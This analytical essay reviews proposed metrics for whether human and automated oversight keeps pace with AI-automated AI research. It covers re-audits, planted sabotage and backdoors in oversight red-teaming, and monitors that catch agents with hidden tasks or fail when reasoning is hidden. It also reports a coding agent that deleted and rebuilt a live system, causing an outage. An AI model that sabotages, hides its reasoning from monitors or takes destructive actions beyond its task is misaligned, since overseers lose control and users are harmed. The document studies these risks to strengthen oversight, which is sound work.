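*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies that use AI to do AI research. Several concern the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by making the work larger and harder while leaving fewer researchers to check it. It could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept for themselves.

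If the collapse claim is right, the gap must keep growing as AI becomes more complex. If the oversight case is right, enough effort can stop it from growing. Four measurements could help to tell which is happening:

| Measurement | If control is collapsing | If oversight can keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Re-audits of old models with new tools | Each generation's original audit turns out to have caught a smaller share of misbehaviour | The share caught holds steady or rises |
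| Planted errors caught as AI output grows | The catch rate falls even when review effort grows too | The catch rate holds steady at a cost companies will pay |
| Overseers tested against overseen systems over several generations | The overseen systems improve faster | Overseers improve at least as fast |
| Time from defect to discovery | Serious defects stay hidden for longer | Developers find serious defects sooner, and find more of them |

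### Re-auditing old models

An audit shows how much misbehaviour the auditors found, but not how much they missed. EleutherAI proposes to estimate this by repeating audits of old models with newer tools. Once better tools stop finding much more in a given model, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably close to the latest result.

In this invented example, each figure is the percentage of tasks on which auditors found misbehaviour:

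| Model | 2025 tools | 2026 tools | 2027 tools | 2028 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 2.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 2026 model | – | 2.0% | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| 2027 model | – | – | 2.0% | 6.5% |

The first audit of every model found a misbehaviour rate of 2 per cent, so the published record would show no change. But the results for the 2025 model level off near 4 per cent, which means its first audit found about half of the misbehaviour. The first audit found at most 36 per cent of it in the 2026 model and at most 31 per cent in the 2027 model. Real audits with this pattern would support the collapse claim.

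Anthropic already publishes misbehaviour scores from Petri, an auditing toolkit, and EleutherAI found that the same AI system tends to get a worse score when Anthropic retests it with a newer version of Petri. This fits the theoretical model, but it is a weak test because both sides would expect better tools to find more misbehaviour. The scores are also ratings from 1 to 10, not rates of misbehaviour, and the AI judges that assigned them changed as well. Nobody yet has a series long enough to show where the scores level off.

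To build one, companies would have to save old models, old auditing tools and a representative sample of the work the models did. Saving the work is difficult when an agent has searched the web, since the pages it read may change. The results also come late. In the example, nobody could be confident about the 2025 model until 2028. EleutherAI suggests that companies could allow for the delay by using older models, which auditors know better, to build new ones.

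### Planting errors as output grows

In what Chan and colleagues call oversight red-teaming, a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate test results in a sealed-off copy of its normal working environment, and counts how many of these actions the company's oversight catches. The test doesn't show whether AI would do such things without instructions, and a system may behave differently in a copy. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* adds that the method mainly tests automated monitors, so to test its human reviewers, a company would also need to plant errors in the work they see.

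How the catch rate changes as output grows matters more than the rate itself. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000 code changes that AI agents make in a week and catch 80 per cent of the planted errors. If the agents start making 10,000 changes and the reviewers still read 1,000 at random, they will catch about 8 per cent. But if AI filters choose which 1,000 they read and they still catch 75 per cent, the filters have made up for nearly all of the extra volume.

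The same company could test difficulty by planting subtler errors without increasing the amount of work. It could test coupling by planting errors that cause harm only when two agents' work is combined. It would then know which kind of complexity was making its reviewers miss errors. It would need to plant a fairly large number of errors, because with 100 errors and a catch rate of 80 per cent, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take 400 planted errors.

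### Overseers and overseen systems

Engels and colleagues used Elo experiments to compare how fast overseers and the systems they oversee improve, but only over a narrow range of models. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) outlines a plan to establish scaling laws for automated monitors, which would describe how a monitor's effectiveness changes with factors such as its ability.

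Researchers could test monitors from every generation against saboteurs from every generation. If this year's monitors catch this year's saboteurs as often as last year's monitors caught last year's, oversight is keeping pace. Every monitor would need the same kind of access, because in the studies EleutherAI reviews, monitors caught between 30 and 90 per cent of agents with hidden tasks, depending partly on whether the monitors could read the agents' reasoning. But if new models show less of their reasoning, the test should include that loss, because real overseers would face it too.

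Researchers also need a common scale of ability for models released years apart. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. It can help forecast how capable the model will be, but it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code. A model could become much better at hiding sabotage while its pretraining loss stayed the same, so researchers should also compare finished models.

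### From defect to discovery

Chan and colleagues also propose regular reviews of defects in AI-generated work. For a random sample of code changes, data analyses and other output, a company would record who or what reviewed each item, which defects turned up later, how serious they were and when someone found them. Comparing items with different amounts of review would help show whether review was useful.

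Anthropic did something similar with its own code and estimates that if Claude had reviewed every change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai, before they reached users. The company's engineers had missed these bugs, so this is evidence that AI can add to human oversight. The bugs were presumably ordinary mistakes, though, and an AI reviewer might do worse with errors that another AI system had hidden on purpose.

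Time to discovery can be misleading by itself. Defects that nobody has found yet don't count towards the average, so recent work always seems to have had its defects found quickly. A company can partly correct for this by allowing every year's work the same length of time for defects to emerge, then comparing the share of each year's known defects that it found within, say, 90 days. A related problem in cybersecurity is that organisations can detect intruders faster without becoming more likely to detect them at all. According to figures that EleutherAI cites, the time organisations take to detect intruders fell from about 205 days to 11 over a decade, but the share of intrusions they detected themselves stayed near 43 per cent.

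### Who can check the numbers

Companies hold most of this information, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate how much they have automated if they fear government intervention. A list of actions that require human approval can also mislead, since the approval may be a formality.

Outside evaluators would help, and Anthropic plans to have them monitor metrics like the ones it publishes about its own oversight. If a company withholds evidence, evaluators can at least say so. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing.

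### What would count against each view

If AI output grew a hundredfold over several generations of more capable models, and catch rates and re-audit results held steady at a cost companies were willing to pay, the collapse claim would look wrong for systems of that kind. Its supporters could still say that the decline will come later, so to keep the claim testable, they would need to specify in advance how capable AI must become before they expect the decline to begin.

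The case for oversight depends on good design, so failure at a careless company wouldn't refute it. Failure after a serious effort would be much stronger evidence against it. According to EleutherAI's model, tripling monitoring effort should keep uncooperative AI below 10 per cent. If several companies did this and their catch rates still fell with each new AI model, defenders of oversight would have to explain why. Their case would also be weaker if effective oversight cost more than any company in a competitive market would pay.

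The results could also be mixed. Catch rates might hold steady as volume grows but fall as the work gets harder. The collapse claim would then be wrong about volume but might still be right about difficulty, which is a good reason to test the two separately.

Even clear results might not lead to action. *Comprehension Audits* objects that metrics like those of Chan and colleagues don't include a threshold for excessive automation. It also quotes an AI researcher's warning that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to mark. Chan and colleagues point out that many of their metrics describe automation that has already happened, so there may be little time to respond when a bad trend appears.

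### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

If none of the measurements shows a problem, people may be in control, or they may have stopped noticing problems. The observed rate of misbehaviour is the true rate multiplied by the share that monitors catch. An observed rate of 2.5 per cent could mean that monitors catch half of a true rate of 5 per cent, or a tenth of a true rate of 25 per cent.

For every safe future in EleutherAI's simulations, there was a dangerous one whose observed rate of misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the safe one's indefinitely. The rate still helped to predict which futures were safe. Of the futures in which it was no higher than today's at the point when AI began to contribute as much as people, 60 per cent turned out safe, compared with 29 per cent of those in which it was higher. If METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work is right,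 the company may already be close to that point, and a low observed rate there would be mildly reassuring.

Evidence from outside the companies is limited too. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked for public signs that an AI system had escaped human control. They found that developers mostly test models before release, while much of the risk arises later, when organisations are using them. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent assigned a routine bug at Amazon's cloud business decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Many of the most useful traces of such behaviour are in private logs. The researchers also had no confirmed case of lost control to test their methods on, so nobody knows whether they would detect one.

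Planting errors shows how much sabotage the monitors would catch, which makes a record with no detected sabotage more informative. Suppose monitors find no sabotage in 3,000 tasks. If they catch 80 per cent of planted sabotage, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the real rate is below about one task in 800. If they catch only 10 per cent, it can be equally confident only that the rate is below about one in 100. Both figures assume that real sabotage is as easy to find as planted sabotage. That assumption is least likely to be true when the AI system is more capable than the people who designed the test.
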